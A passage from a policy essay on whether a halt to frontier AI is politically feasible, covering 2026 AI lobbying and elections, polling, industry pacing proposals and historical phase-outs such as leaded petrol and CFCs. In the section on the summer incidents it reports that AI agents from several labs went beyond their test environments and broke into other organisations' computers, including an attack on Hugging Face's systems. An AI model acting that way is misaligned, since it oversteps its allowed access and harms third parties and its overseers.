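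In South Carolina, the money may even have hurt Graham. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won by more than four points. Olson's argument is weaker in a case like this, because a candidate who wants the seat does the organising and supporters need only vote. But Graham was a Republican and might have lost anyway, since Democrats won control of Congress that night. Pro-AI groups had spent $18.5 million on Republicans and $11 million on Democrats (Rouhandeh, 2026, *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms*), so a bad year for Republicans was likely to make the industry's record look worse.

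Unpopular industries can also campaign on subjects other than themselves. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that before a Texas primary in March, an arm of Leading the Future spent about $372,000 on an advertisement that presented Chris Gober as a "MAGA warrior" and never explicitly mentioned AI. Gober won the nomination. A voter who distrusted AI could have watched the advertisement without knowing who paid for it or why.

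An analyst quoted in Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) thought that one junior member of Congress would have little effect on AI policy, and that the super PACs mainly wanted to send a message to other candidates. This deterrent effect would matter most for a halt, but it is also the hardest to measure, since election filings won't show whether a legislator dropped a bill because of what happened to Bores.

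### The fight over state laws

Leading the Future's main demand is federal pre-emption, a national law that overrides state AI laws. The first serious attempt was a clause in the 2025 budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing their AI laws for ten years. The House passed the bill with the clause in May. State attorneys general from both parties and a group of Republican governors objected. Supporters in the Senate tried to save the clause by softening it, but on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

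By November 2025, Republican lawmakers were looking for another way to pass federal pre-emption of state AI laws (Quinlan, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, 2025). President Trump warned states in December not to regulate AI, but six months later they were increasingly doing so (ABC News, *Trump tried to block state AI regulations*, 2026).

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed a compromise, a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. It would freeze state laws on AI development for three years and require twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind. Unions and consumer advocates objected, and House Democrats rejected the draft within hours (Tech Times, *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years*, 2026). A safety group told Roll Call that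 the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (*Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). In July, House members introduced a separate bill based on the draft, proposing audits and transparency reports (Baeza Garcia, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, 2026). At the end of November the privacy group EPIC was still contesting federal efforts to override state laws (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026).

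The 99 to 1 vote is good evidence that the industry can't simply buy the law it wants. It is much harder to tell how far lobbying shaped the proposals. The June draft looks like a bargain between the two camps, because it combined a freeze that Leading the Future would welcome with audits that Public First would welcome. Obernolte and Trahan may also have reached that compromise without either group, and lobbying disclosures don't record who asked for which clause. Lobbying is also not the only reason that AI bills haven't passed. Members have introduced at least 99 bills related to AI in this Congress, and most bills in any Congress fail.

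The fight over pre-emption is also an imperfect guide to a fight over a halt. The industry needs both chambers to pass pre-emption, but it can prevent a halt by law by blocking the bill in either one. Companies that lose badly when they ask for new legislation could still be strong enough to block legislation they oppose.

### Divisions within the industry

By late June, super PACs that wanted more AI safeguards had spent nearly $28 million on the elections, and opposing super PACs had spent $22 million, Fortune (2026) reported. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs a group that campaigns for AI safety, told Project On Government Oversight that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation", which was not true of the super PACs. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counts more than $180 million in political donations from AI companies and a few rich individuals,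 and warns that such a small group can drown out everyone else. The warning is reasonable, but the total includes donors who were spending against each other.

This division makes it harder for the industry to prevent moderate regulation, but it would probably matter less in a fight over a halt. Both camps support some rules, differing mainly over how strict these should be and whether they should replace state laws. Public First's non-profit opposes freezing state laws "without adequate federal safeguards", which leaves room for a deal. A halt would deprive both OpenAI and Anthropic of most of the growth their investors have paid for, so the two sides would have a strong reason to stop fighting each other.

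Opponents outside the industry are less likely to change sides. Unions already have members, staff and money, so they don't have to solve Olson's collective-action problem from scratch. Builders and manufacturers squeezed by the data-centre boom also have an interest in slowing it, though they may not connect their difficulties to it. Unions may not all take the same side, since an electricians' union that gets work from data centres might support the AI companies.

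### Who should set the pace

Some company leaders ask for limits on their own industry. Altman and Musk responded favourably to Amodei's September plan for pacing AI. Karpf believes Amodei is sincere but thinks each of his proposals would benefit Anthropic, and that Anthropic would revise any that got in its way. Amodei wants the government to require every leading developer to adopt tests and audits that Anthropic already has in place.

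Such rules can protect large companies because the cost of compliance is partly fixed. If audits cost $50 million a year, Anthropic would spend less than 0.1% of its revenue on them, while a company with revenue of $100 million would spend half. A company that small can't afford to train a frontier model, so a rule that covered only frontier developers wouldn't apply to it. The effect would be greater on a mid-sized company trying to catch up with the leaders.

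Karpf's objection to the enforcement is stronger. Amodei proposes that outside evaluators work inside each company with much the same access as employees, and compares them to the supervisors regulators place in banks. Karpf replies that bank supervisors are there because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. He argues that evaluators who earn a fifth as much as the employees beside them will eventually apply for jobs at the company. He expects a relationship like the one between Enron and Arthur Andersen, the auditor that approved the energy company's misleading accounts.

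Amodei's essay offers a partial answer. He agrees that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom, so he wants common commitments. He says the evaluators would let outsiders check that companies keep their promises, and Anthropic committed to accepting the evaluators without waiting for its competitors.

A rule can benefit the company that proposes it and still make AI safer, so a company's motives are weak evidence of whether its proposal is good. It is more useful to check whether the company still supports a limit once complying becomes expensive. Companies that help write the rules can leave out the expensive ones, which is a good reason to have legislators write them. A long halt would hurt the leading companies most, so no company would propose one to protect its position.

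### Whether company power can be reversed

Barnett considers company influence easier to reverse than society's dependence on AI. A plausible reason is that much of this influence comes from donations and access to officials, which a new law or a lost election can take away. The influence also depends on politicians' fear of the industry, which can disappear quickly.

AI super PACs copied the methods of Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, which took credit when Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio lost his seat in 2024. In 2026 the industry spent $64 million to keep Brown from returning to the Senate, but he won. According to White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were the favourites but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. White thinks much of the industry's leverage in Congress came from a reputation for dominance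 that it no longer has. The AI super PACs were avoiding contested races within months of their largest primary.

AI companies' own spending may have contributed to this. Industry-backed groups made AI more visible to voters as they tried to influence the debate, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026). All this supports Barnett's rating as far as elections are concerned and contradicts the idea that companies' political power can only grow.

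The evidence is weaker for less visible kinds of influence. Lobbyists don't need voters' approval, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent 23% more on lobbying in the third quarter than in the second, as the super PACs were pulling back. Companies will also gain influence if dependence on AI leads hospitals, banks and the Pentagon to oppose restrictions on their behalf, and no campaign-finance law would change that.

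Barnett adds that companies could use their own models to persuade the public and cites a case in which an AI company apparently funded an AI-generated news site to discredit its critics. If such methods worked well, public opinion would become a less reliable check on the industry. The midterms suggest these methods don't yet work well enough to make AI popular.

Reversal also takes time, because Americans won't elect another Congress until November 2028. At its recent pace, Anthropic could replace its leading models about four times before then.

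## Public opinion, incidents and the restraint that followed

Supporters of a late halt expect frightening events to persuade people who were not persuaded by warnings. The first real test of this came in the summer of 2026, when AI agents from several leading companies broke into computer systems without permission. By December, both companies and governments had responded.

### How alarm turns into policy

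The political scientist Thomas Birkland called such occurrences "focusing events" in *After Disaster* (1997). They are sudden and fairly rare, they do harm or suggest that greater harm is possible, and the public and officials learn of them at almost the same time. Birkland compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, and found that an event has little effect by itself. Congress was more likely to discuss preventing damage after earthquakes than after hurricanes, partly because an organised community of scientists and engineers had worked on earthquake safety for years and had proposals ready.

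John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) explains why preparation matters. Kingdon distinguished the problems officials have noticed, the proposals specialists have worked out, and the politics of the day, such as the public mood and who holds office. These mostly develop separately. When all three come together, a policy window opens. It usually closes soon, because officials may feel that they have dealt with the problem, another event may distract them, or nobody may have a workable plan. Congress had failed for some fourteen years to agree on a law on oil spills when the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled its oil off Alaska in March 1989. Much of the drafting was already done by then, and Congress passed a law 17 months later.

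In *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972), Anthony Downs described how public attention to a problem fades. People are at first alarmed and confident of a solution, then gradually lose interest as they learn what it costs and who would have to give something up. Downs expected this issue-attention cycle mainly where a problem hurts a minority and the arrangements that cause it benefit many others. He added that the agencies and programmes created during the alarm usually outlast it.

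In the earlier model of will and cost, an incident temporarily raised the loss people would accept. If Downs is right, a law passed during that time could keep restraining companies after the public stops paying attention, whereas a promise might not.

### What Americans want

Americans' dislike of AI grew mostly before the summer incidents. In March 2026, 55% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, 11 points more than in April 2025, according to The Star's *More than half of US says AI likely to harm them* (2026). The same pollster found 53% in September, according to Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

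Opinion about the pace of AI has been similarly steady, with no sign of a jump after the incidents. In February, Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) put the share who thought AI was advancing too quickly at 63%. An Economist/YouGov poll in May found 71%, according to Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026). In late September, a poll of 2,140 adults by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC found 64%, according to Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026). The pollsters offered somewhat different answer options (16% of Pew's respondents chose "not sure"), so small differences between the polls mean little.

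The share of Americans who say they are angry about AI did rise, from 19% in late 2024 to 30% in August 2026, according to Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026). Two readings are not enough to tell how much of that increase came from the summer.

Dependence on AI has not so far made it popular. Quinnipiac University reported in March that Americans were using AI more while their views of it soured. Yet the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026) found that 29% of heavy users expected AI's effect on the country to be negative, compared with 54% of people who had not used it in the past month, and the gap remained after the researchers controlled for party, age, income and education. Perhaps people who like AI use it more, or perhaps using it does win people over but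 something else outweighed that effect.

Support for regulation is much broader than support for a halt. In September 2025, 80% of adults told Gallup that the government should maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if AI develops more slowly, according to a polling memo from Public Citizen (2026), a consumer group. A year later, Quinnipiac found that 86% supported requiring companies to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development". That June, 86% of 1,007 likely voters wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems, according to the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026).

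These majorities are weaker evidence of public support than they seem, because the only drawback in the questions is slower AI. Someone who already thinks AI is moving too fast gives up nothing by agreeing to slow it down. Respondents might answer differently if they were told that slowing AI would also lower the value of their pensions.

Support for a halt depends heavily on the alternatives offered. When Quinnipiac gave people four options for the pace of development, some 30% chose to stop developing powerful systems until their safety can be evaluated, and 47% chose to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, also from September, likewise found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

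Support for a pause roughly doubles when polls don't offer slower development as an option. In September, Data for Progress, a polling firm, asked more than 1,300 likely voters about a bill to pause advanced AI until a new regulator had set rules and to ban superintelligence permanently. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, reported that 68% were in favour, including 63% of Republicans, and 25% were against. The question combined the two measures, so the result doesn't show how many people support each one separately. In October 2025, a survey for the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for a pause, found just under two thirds in favour of an immediate pause until safety is proven.

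The two sets of results are compatible. A halt seems to be the first choice of about three in ten Americans and acceptable to about two thirds. That is encouraging for supporters of a halt, since passing a law depends more on whether voters accept it than on whether it is their first choice. But a politician who wants to satisfy the same voters can offer a slowdown instead.

AI also ranks low among voters' priorities. In Gallup's *Most Important Problem*, which records Americans' answers in their own words, no more than 1% named technology as the country's most important problem in any month from April to October 2026, while 17% named the cost of living in October. A voter can believe that AI is out of control and still choose a candidate based on the cost of living.

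Neither party has much to gain from the issue yet. Labow reports that 23% of adults trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% thought neither could do a good job. That could change if one party took the lead on the issue, but in the autumn of 2026 a legislator could ignore the 64% at little risk.

### The votes against data centres

Voters did act on one AI issue. On 3 November they sided against data centres in nearly every local ballot measure about them. CNBC counted 41 measures in ten states, most of them proposing some restriction on construction, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota. Such measures tend to reach the ballot where opponents are already organised, so the result probably exaggerates national opposition. But the Annenberg survey of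 1,320 adults, which ended in July, found that 61% opposed new data centres in their area, up from 49% a few months earlier.

People object to AI data centres mainly because of the effects on their own community. In a Quinnipiac poll of 1,397 adults in March, 65% opposed an AI data centre in their community, with 72% citing electricity costs and 64% citing water use, Texas Scorecard (2026) reported. Annenberg found that opposition to data centres rose by 12 points while views of AI in general, and of how much the government should regulate it, did not change. Opposition was also about equally common among heavy AI users (60%) and people who never used AI (64%). If fear of what the models might do were driving the opposition, views of AI would probably have changed too.

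A company can often meet such objections without reducing its AI training, by paying for its own power supply, recycling its cooling water or building in the next county. Navigator Research also polled people on data centres and found that protecting consumers from higher costs and environmental damage appealed to them more than simply slowing or stopping construction.

Enough local refusals could still slow the industry. If computing capacity doubled every 20 months, roughly the rate at which data-centre spending is growing in Slok's figures, losing a tenth of the planned capacity would delay the buildout by about three months. There would be almost no delay if the companies built the same capacity in Canada or the Gulf instead.

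The stronger link to a halt is political. William Lawrence won a Democratic nomination for Congress in Michigan in August partly by campaigning on data centres. After several AI researchers warned publicly in September that their industry was endangering everyone, he called for a pause on both data-centre construction and model development, Common Dreams reported. Other candidates could do the same, since people who have organised against a data centre already have meetings, mailing lists and a common opponent. However, most of these people would still have to be persuaded to support a halt to AI development.

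Local objections, however, have led to legal restrictions, while fear of rogue AI has not. By the time of the Annenberg survey, New York and Texas had paused permits for large data centres.

### From the incidents to the end of November

Over the summer, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta disclosed that their models had gone beyond their test environments, in some cases into other organisations' computers. In the worst incident, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face's systems. Amodei wrote that nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. The incidents drew attention mainly because of what a more capable swarm of agents might do.

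In early September Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the bill that Data for Progress later polled. No other prominent American politician has proposed anything closer to a halt in response. The same week as the poll, researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who helps lead Anthropic's alignment work, said the risk from present models was low but put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%.

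Amodei published his proposal for pacing AI on 12 September. Besides embedded evaluators, he wanted companies in democracies to agree on limits to the rate of progress, and democratic governments to coordinate with authoritarian ones as far as possible. Musk replied, "Dario is right", and Altman told staff that OpenAI was considering slowing down, according to *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026). The week before, OpenAI had postponed the launch of its Astra model to strengthen its safeguards.

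On 29 September, leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers of control: a company monitors its models, an internal team checks the monitoring, an outside auditor checks both, and an independent committee of the board oversees everyone. President Trump called the accord morally binding, but it created no legal requirements. Basu reported that OpenAI launched a large set of new products the same day.

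On 9 November, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

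Both leading labs made further announcements on 30 November. Anthropic said it had delayed pretraining its next model from November to January so that it could improve security, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model* (2026). Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training. Anthropic also introduced an experimental 14-day wait before using a new frontier model to improve the next one. The proposed law that Amodei outlined that day would require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

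Altman and Brockman proposed that the labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A lab would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). They suggested measuring progress by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied on 4 December that this measure would be easy to game, but offered to work on the problem with OpenAI. The labs agree on the need for limits but not yet on how to measure them.

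| Step | What was binding | What it slowed |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei's proposal, 12 September | Only Anthropic's own promise to admit evaluators | No training run |
| Replies of Altman and Musk | Nothing | No training run |
| White House accord, 29 September | Nothing in law | No training run |
| Paris Call, 9 November | Nothing in law, with no deadlines or common risk limits | No training run |
| Anthropic's delay, 30 November | Only the company's own decision | Pretraining of one model, by at least six weeks |
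| Anthropic's 14-day wait, 30 November | Only the company's own decision | The use of each new model in capabilities research |
| OpenAI's proposed limits, 30 November | Nothing unless other labs agree | Nothing yet |

Lifland reports that in the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, Anthropic's six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, an estimate he thinks is slightly too low. The effect is small because only pretraining stops. Anthropic's researchers, and the AI that assists them, keep finding better methods, which can benefit the AI model that begins training in January. In the same forecasting model, a 60- to 90-day wait applied to every improvement from January 2027 would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months. Slowing the use of AI in research therefore seems to matter much more than postponing a single training run.

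The delay didn't cost Anthropic's shareholders anything visible either. The company's shares rose by about 8% in early trading that day, according to Parekh.

### Further than in 2023, but no halt

No leading lab heeded the 2023 open letter calling for a pause, but companies have clearly moved toward restraint since then. In 2026 the head of Anthropic asked for limits on the whole industry, two of his main rivals broadly agreed, and Anthropic postponed a training run. But the delay is only about a quarter as long as the pause the letter asked for, and it applies only to Anthropic.

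Washington has not clearly gone further in 2026 than it did in 2023. President Biden's reporting order, which grew out of the concern of 2023, was legally binding while it lasted. The alarm of 2026 led to a hotline to Beijing and an accord that requires nothing. The June order against two Anthropic models was binding, but it restricted use rather than training.

Kingdon's theory explains the outcome fairly well. The accord needed no vote in Congress, and it suited both a president who opposed a slowdown and companies that already accepted some outside checks. The Sanders and Casar bill was also ready in time, but it faced the same president and a Republican Congress. An international halt was less ready because many of the devices needed to verify it were still prototypes.

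People who favour an early halt can reasonably say that the incidents were the kind of warning others had told them to wait for, and that training carried on almost as before. People who would wait can answer that incidents that hurt nobody moved the industry this far, so one that hurt thousands would move governments much further. I think the first argument is stronger on the speed of the response and the second on its direction, though even the direction is uncertain. Amodei said that no particular incident prompted the November delay, although he gave the attack on Hugging Face as one of two reasons for wanting to slow down in September. The alarm may also have helped to produce an accord that lets officials consider the matter closed.

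It is too early to know whether the events of summer 2026 will lead to legislation, or whether the companies will keep their promises once the news coverage fades. If Congress moved as fast as it did after the Exxon Valdez spill, a law would arrive around January 2028, which could be too late if AI research speeds up dramatically in 2027. The Democrats who won control of Congress in November do not take their seats until January 2027, and the president can veto what they pass.

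### Whether job losses would matter more

Far more Americans expect AI to reduce jobs overall than fear for their own. The share who think it will reduce job opportunities rose from 56% in April 2025 to 70% in March 2026, while the share who fear for their own job rose from 21% to 30%, according to GovTech's *How many Americans are worried that AI will make their jobs obsolete?* (2026). A CBS News (2026) poll of 2,064 adults in May found that 65% expected fewer jobs. Ortutay and Sanders (2026) reported in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that about eight in ten adults want the government to make protecting workers a high priority, roughly as many as want it to keep AI under human control.

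Job losses could escape Downs's cycle even if the summer's incidents do not. The incidents harmed very few people, so the public can easily lose interest in them. People who lose their jobs think about it every day, and so do their relatives and neighbours. Unions could turn their anger into votes. But in Gallup's October figures only 1% of Americans named unemployment as the country's main problem, so the fear of job losses is not yet a political priority.

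Unemployment also tends to build up gradually. If the rate rises by a tenth of a point each month, Congress has no obvious moment to act, and politicians can blame interest rates or imports instead of AI.

Even if voters did blame AI for job losses, they might not ask for a halt on training. Suppose today's model has replaced 40 of a company's 100 support staff, and its successor would replace another 40. A pause that covered only training would protect the second group but wouldn't help the first, who have already lost their jobs and are probably angriest. They would gain more from unemployment pay, retraining or a ban on using AI for that work, and a government could provide any of these while letting the labs continue training.

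Safety incidents are more directly about the models, but they don't always give people a reason to support a halt. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 52% of respondents were more worried about people using AI to do harm, and 33% were more worried about AI agents doing harm on their own. Someone more worried about misuse by people might reasonably call for better safeguards and longer prison sentences before calling for a halt to training.

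Job losses therefore seem more likely than safety incidents to make AI a lasting priority for voters, but less likely to make them want a halt. A halt may be most politically feasible if a serious incident happens when many people are already losing work. The incident would give Congress a reason to act on the models themselves, and the job losses would keep voters interested while it did.

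## How entrenched technologies were phased out in the past

Societies have sometimes given up things they depended on heavily, though nobody has yet halted a technology quite like frontier AI. Some acted after a frightening event, and others only once a replacement was ready. Britain abolished slavery at great expense, even though most of the voters who demanded it stood to gain nothing financially.

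### Leaded petrol

In December 1921 Thomas Midgley of General Motors found that a few grams of tetraethyl lead in a gallon of petrol stopped engines from knocking, which happens when fuel ignites too early. People had known for centuries that lead was poisonous. *Ethyl* (Kovarik, 2005) describes how scientists at Yale, Harvard and MIT warned General Motors about the additive before the public controversy. In October 1924 workers making it at a New Jersey refinery began hallucinating and became violent. Seven of them died, as did at least twelve workers at two other plants.

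New York City, Philadelphia and New Jersey banned leaded gasoline. Few drivers depended on it yet, so stopping should have been easy. But the makers, a partnership of General Motors, Standard Oil and the chemical company DuPont, insisted that nothing else would work. Midgley told chemists in 1925 that lead was the only material available, although his laboratory had studied alcohol and he had called it the fuel of the future in his own memos. In January 1926 a committee of medical experts found no good grounds for a ban. It asked for further research, but independent work stalled for about forty years while the industry funded its own studies. Production had stopped only briefly, according to *Relation of blood lead levels and lead in gasoline*, and use did not peak until the 1970s and 1980s.

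Yandell Henderson, a Yale physiologist, predicted in a 1925 speech that leaded petrol would be "in nearly universal use before the public and the government awakens" (quoted in *Dynamic Geochemistry of Tetraethyl Lead Dust during the 20th Century*). By Kovarik's count, 90% of American petrol contained lead between 1930 and 1976.

The phase-out of leaded petrol began mainly to protect catalytic converters rather than health. American carmakers needed the converters to meet new limits on other pollutants, and lead ruins them, so the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) required unleaded petrol for cars with converters from the 1975 model year. When the agency proposed a rule based on health in 1972, the official in charge struggled to find scientists who would support it publicly, according to *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation to Remove Lead*. *The Market-based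 Lead Phasedown* (Newell and Rogers, 2003) reports that lead levels in petrol had fallen by about 80% by the early 1980s, as drivers replaced their old cars and refiners met the first limits on lead.

President Reagan's government then considered relaxing the limits on lead in gasoline. *Leading the Charge*, by Loeb, notes that many refiners who had fought regulation since the 1920s now opposed weakening it. Newell and Rogers explain that several large refiners had already bought equipment to make gasoline without lead, and that strict rules would hurt their smaller competitors more. New evidence about children's health emerged at the same time, and the EPA tightened the limits. It estimated that this would cost $608 million in 1986 and bring about $1.9 billion in benefits from healthier children, cleaner air and lower repair and fuel bills, not counting more than $5 billion from lower blood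 pressure.

The United States banned leaded petrol in 1996. In 2002, 117 countries still used it, and the last sales ended in Algeria in July 2021, according to UNEP's *Era of leaded petrol over* (2021). UNEP estimates that the worldwide phase-out prevents more than 1.2 million premature deaths a year.

### CFCs

Midgley also helped invent chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), and DuPont became their largest producer. Manufacturers used them in refrigerators, air conditioners, aerosol sprays and insulating foam, and to clean electronics. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet radiation. According to Maxwell and Briscoe's *There's Money in the Air* (1997), DuPont promised to stop production if credible research showed a significant threat, but it also warned that related industries contributed $8 billion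 a year to the American economy and employed 200,000 people.

Consumers turned against aerosols, and large brands stopped using CFCs in them before regulators banned most of that use. Interest then faded, and in the early 1980s new reports lowered the predicted ozone loss from 10–15% to 2–4%. DuPont had identified a promising substitute in 1976 and patented a way to make it in 1980, according to Dialogue Earth. But the company stopped funding research on alternatives because customers would not pay more while CFCs were still legal.

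In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Researchers were still arguing about the cause when DuPont backed international limits in September 1986. Maxwell and Briscoe think profit was a large part of the reason. CFCs had become a low-margin business, strict American rules looked likely anyway, and substitutes would sell for five to ten times as much. Customers could afford the higher price because CFCs made up little of the price of the products they bought. If a $500 refrigerator contained $2 of CFCs, a substitute at ten times the price would add only $18.

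The Montreal Protocol of September 1987 required countries to halve production of CFCs by 2000. Six months later a scientific panel found that ozone was already thinning over the northern hemisphere, and within a week DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs. In 1990 governments agreed on a total phase-out and on aid to poorer countries, and the Multilateral Fund began work the following year. It had received about $2 billion by 2005, according to *The Montreal Protocol* (2005). UNEP's *Success in the making* (2012) reports that by 2011 countries had cut their use of ozone-destroying substances by about 98%.

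The ozone hole largely explains why governments acted when they did, but the substitutes and the profits expected from them made a complete phase-out much easier. Negotiators also had a framework convention on the ozone layer to build on, which governments had adopted in March 1985, two months before the British scientists published their discovery of the hole.

### Nuclear power after Fukushima

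In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami caused meltdowns in three reactors at Fukushima, and about 160,000 people fled. Japan had 54 reactors, which supplied about a quarter of its electricity. Operators shut them as they came due for inspection and could not get permission to restart them, so by May 2012 none was running.

Japan managed without its reactors by burning imported gas, oil and coal and by using less power. This was expensive and probably caused deaths. Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2019), in *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle*, estimate that higher electricity prices led to at least 1,280 deaths by 2014 because people heated their homes less. The government never decided to give up nuclear power permanently, and operators kept many reactors in a condition to run again. Yamaguchi (2026), in *Reactor reboot at world's largest nuclear plant highlights flaws*, reports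 that 15 of the 54 reactors have restarted. The latest, at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, restarted during a global oil crisis. Nippon.com's *Mapa de las centrales nucleares de Japón en 2026* (2026) gives the same total for October.

Germany had no nuclear accident of its own, but it decided to abandon nuclear power after the 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan. Its 17 reactors supplied a little over a fifth of its electricity, and Chancellor Angela Merkel's government had extended their lives only months earlier. Days after the disaster, the government ordered the oldest reactors to close for three months. They never reopened, and by the summer parliament had voted to close the rest in stages by the end of 2022. When Russia cut gas supplies in 2022, the government kept the last three running for an extra three and a half months, then closed them in April 2023.

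Fukushima was only part of the reason Germany phased out nuclear power. Germans had campaigned against it since the 1970s, the Greens had built a party partly on the issue, and an earlier government had already passed a phase-out law. The long timetable gave companies time to build replacements. Even so, *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, 2019) estimates that extra pollution, mostly from coal, killed about 1,100 people a year. The government also agreed in 2021 to pay the power companies about €2.4 billion.

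Japan's experience with nuclear power suggests that a country can quickly stop using a technology it relies on heavily, but that this reliance can later lead it to start again. Idle reactors made it easier for Japan to return to nuclear power once fuel became scarce. An AI pause would have the same weakness because its supporters want it to be reversible, and companies with thousands of idle chips would keep asking to use them.

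### Slavery in the British Empire

Britain abolished slavery even though powerful people profited enormously from it. Slavery was an institution rather than a technology, and its harm was clear to its victims without scientific evidence, but its abolition shows that a rich country can give up something very profitable. *Slavery and the British Industrial Revolution*, by Heblich, Redding and Voth, estimates that wealth from slavery raised British income by about as much as a decade of economic growth. In 1805 British colonies grew 55% of the world's sugar, and West Indian sugar was worth about 4% of Britain's national income.

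John Wesley, the founder of Methodism, condemned slavery in a tract in 1774, and an organised campaign began in 1787. By 1792 about 390,000 people had signed petitions against the slave trade, a number equal to nearly a fifth of the country's adult men. The House of Commons voted to end the trade, but the House of Lords shelved the measure. Then war with revolutionary France made ministers suspicious of all reform, and Parliament did not ban the trade until 1807. Parliament abolished slavery itself in 1833, after a large revolt by enslaved people in Jamaica and the Reform Act of 1832, which gave more religious dissenters the vote.

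The owners got £20 million, which HM Treasury (2018) puts at about 40% of a year's government spending. *The collection of slavery compensation, 1835–43* (Anson and Bennett, 2022) describes the payment as part of the compromise that secured abolition. The Act freed more than 800,000 people but gave them no money, and it let owners make them work unpaid for up to six more years, though this system ended early, in 1838. The government borrowed to pay the owners, and Full Fact's *This is what we know about the government loan* traces the debt through later bonds to its final repayment in 2015.

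*Explaining Costly International Moral Action* (Kaufmann and Pape, 1999) estimates that ending the slave trade and slavery cost Britain an average of 1.8% of national income a year for sixty years. Compensation to slave owners accounts for only about a twentieth of that. Most of the rest is lost trade, which is harder to estimate because nobody knows how much business Britain would otherwise have kept.

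Britain also acted largely alone at first, and its rivals took over the slave trade it had given up. Traders still shipped about 525,000 people per decade across the Atlantic between 1811 and 1850. Britain's share of world sugar fell to 15% by 1850. It spent decades using warships, money and threats to stop other countries from trading slaves, and about 5,000 British people died in the effort. Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025) describes Gwee and Tan's study of parliamentary votes on whether to end the naval patrols. They found that moral conviction explained support for the patrols better than economic interest did.

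Kaufmann and Pape stress that many campaigners also feared for Britain, because they believed God would punish a nation that tolerated slavery. Unlike a nuclear meltdown, this danger could not be seen, but people believed in it strongly enough to accept large losses. The campaigners had only a small number of committed members in Parliament, but they were also useful allies for both main parties, which is the more promising precedent for opponents of AI.

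### Chemical weapons

Armies used poison gas on a large scale in the First World War, even though an 1899 declaration had banned shells designed to spread it. The 1925 Geneva Protocol banned the use of chemical weapons in war but let countries keep making them, and many signatories reserved the right to retaliate in kind. Stockpiles therefore grew for decades. Italy used gas in Ethiopia in the 1930s, and Iraq used it against Iran and its own Kurdish citizens in the 1980s.

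Governments banned the use of chemical weapons in 1925 but did not agree to ban possession until 1993. The new convention came into force in 1997 and allowed inspectors to check that countries were destroying the weapons they had declared. The United States destroyed its last declared weapon on 7 July 2023, after more than 30 years of work, according to VOA. By then the OPCW, which runs the inspections, had verified the destruction of 72,304 tonnes (OPCW, 2023). Four countries were still outside the convention, and the OPCW's director-general warned of recent attacks with toxic chemicals.

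States depended fairly little on chemical weapons. Masks and protective suits blunt the effect of gas on a prepared army, wind can blow it back, and the great powers had nuclear and conventional weapons instead. As Scharre and Lamberth's work on arms control would predict, states gave up a weapon that was horrifying and not very useful, but they still needed inspections.

### Stopping before there are many users

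Some technologies never became entrenched. In the late 1960s the American government was paying Boeing to develop a supersonic airliner. Opponents objected to the cost, the noise and possible damage to the atmosphere, and in March 1971 Congress cut off the funding, even though Britain, France and the Soviet Union were building their own supersonic airliners. The decision hurt Boeing's workers, but passengers had not yet come to depend on supersonic flight. The United States banned civil supersonic flight over land in 1973, and the ban was still in force when President Trump ordered officials to lift it in 2025.

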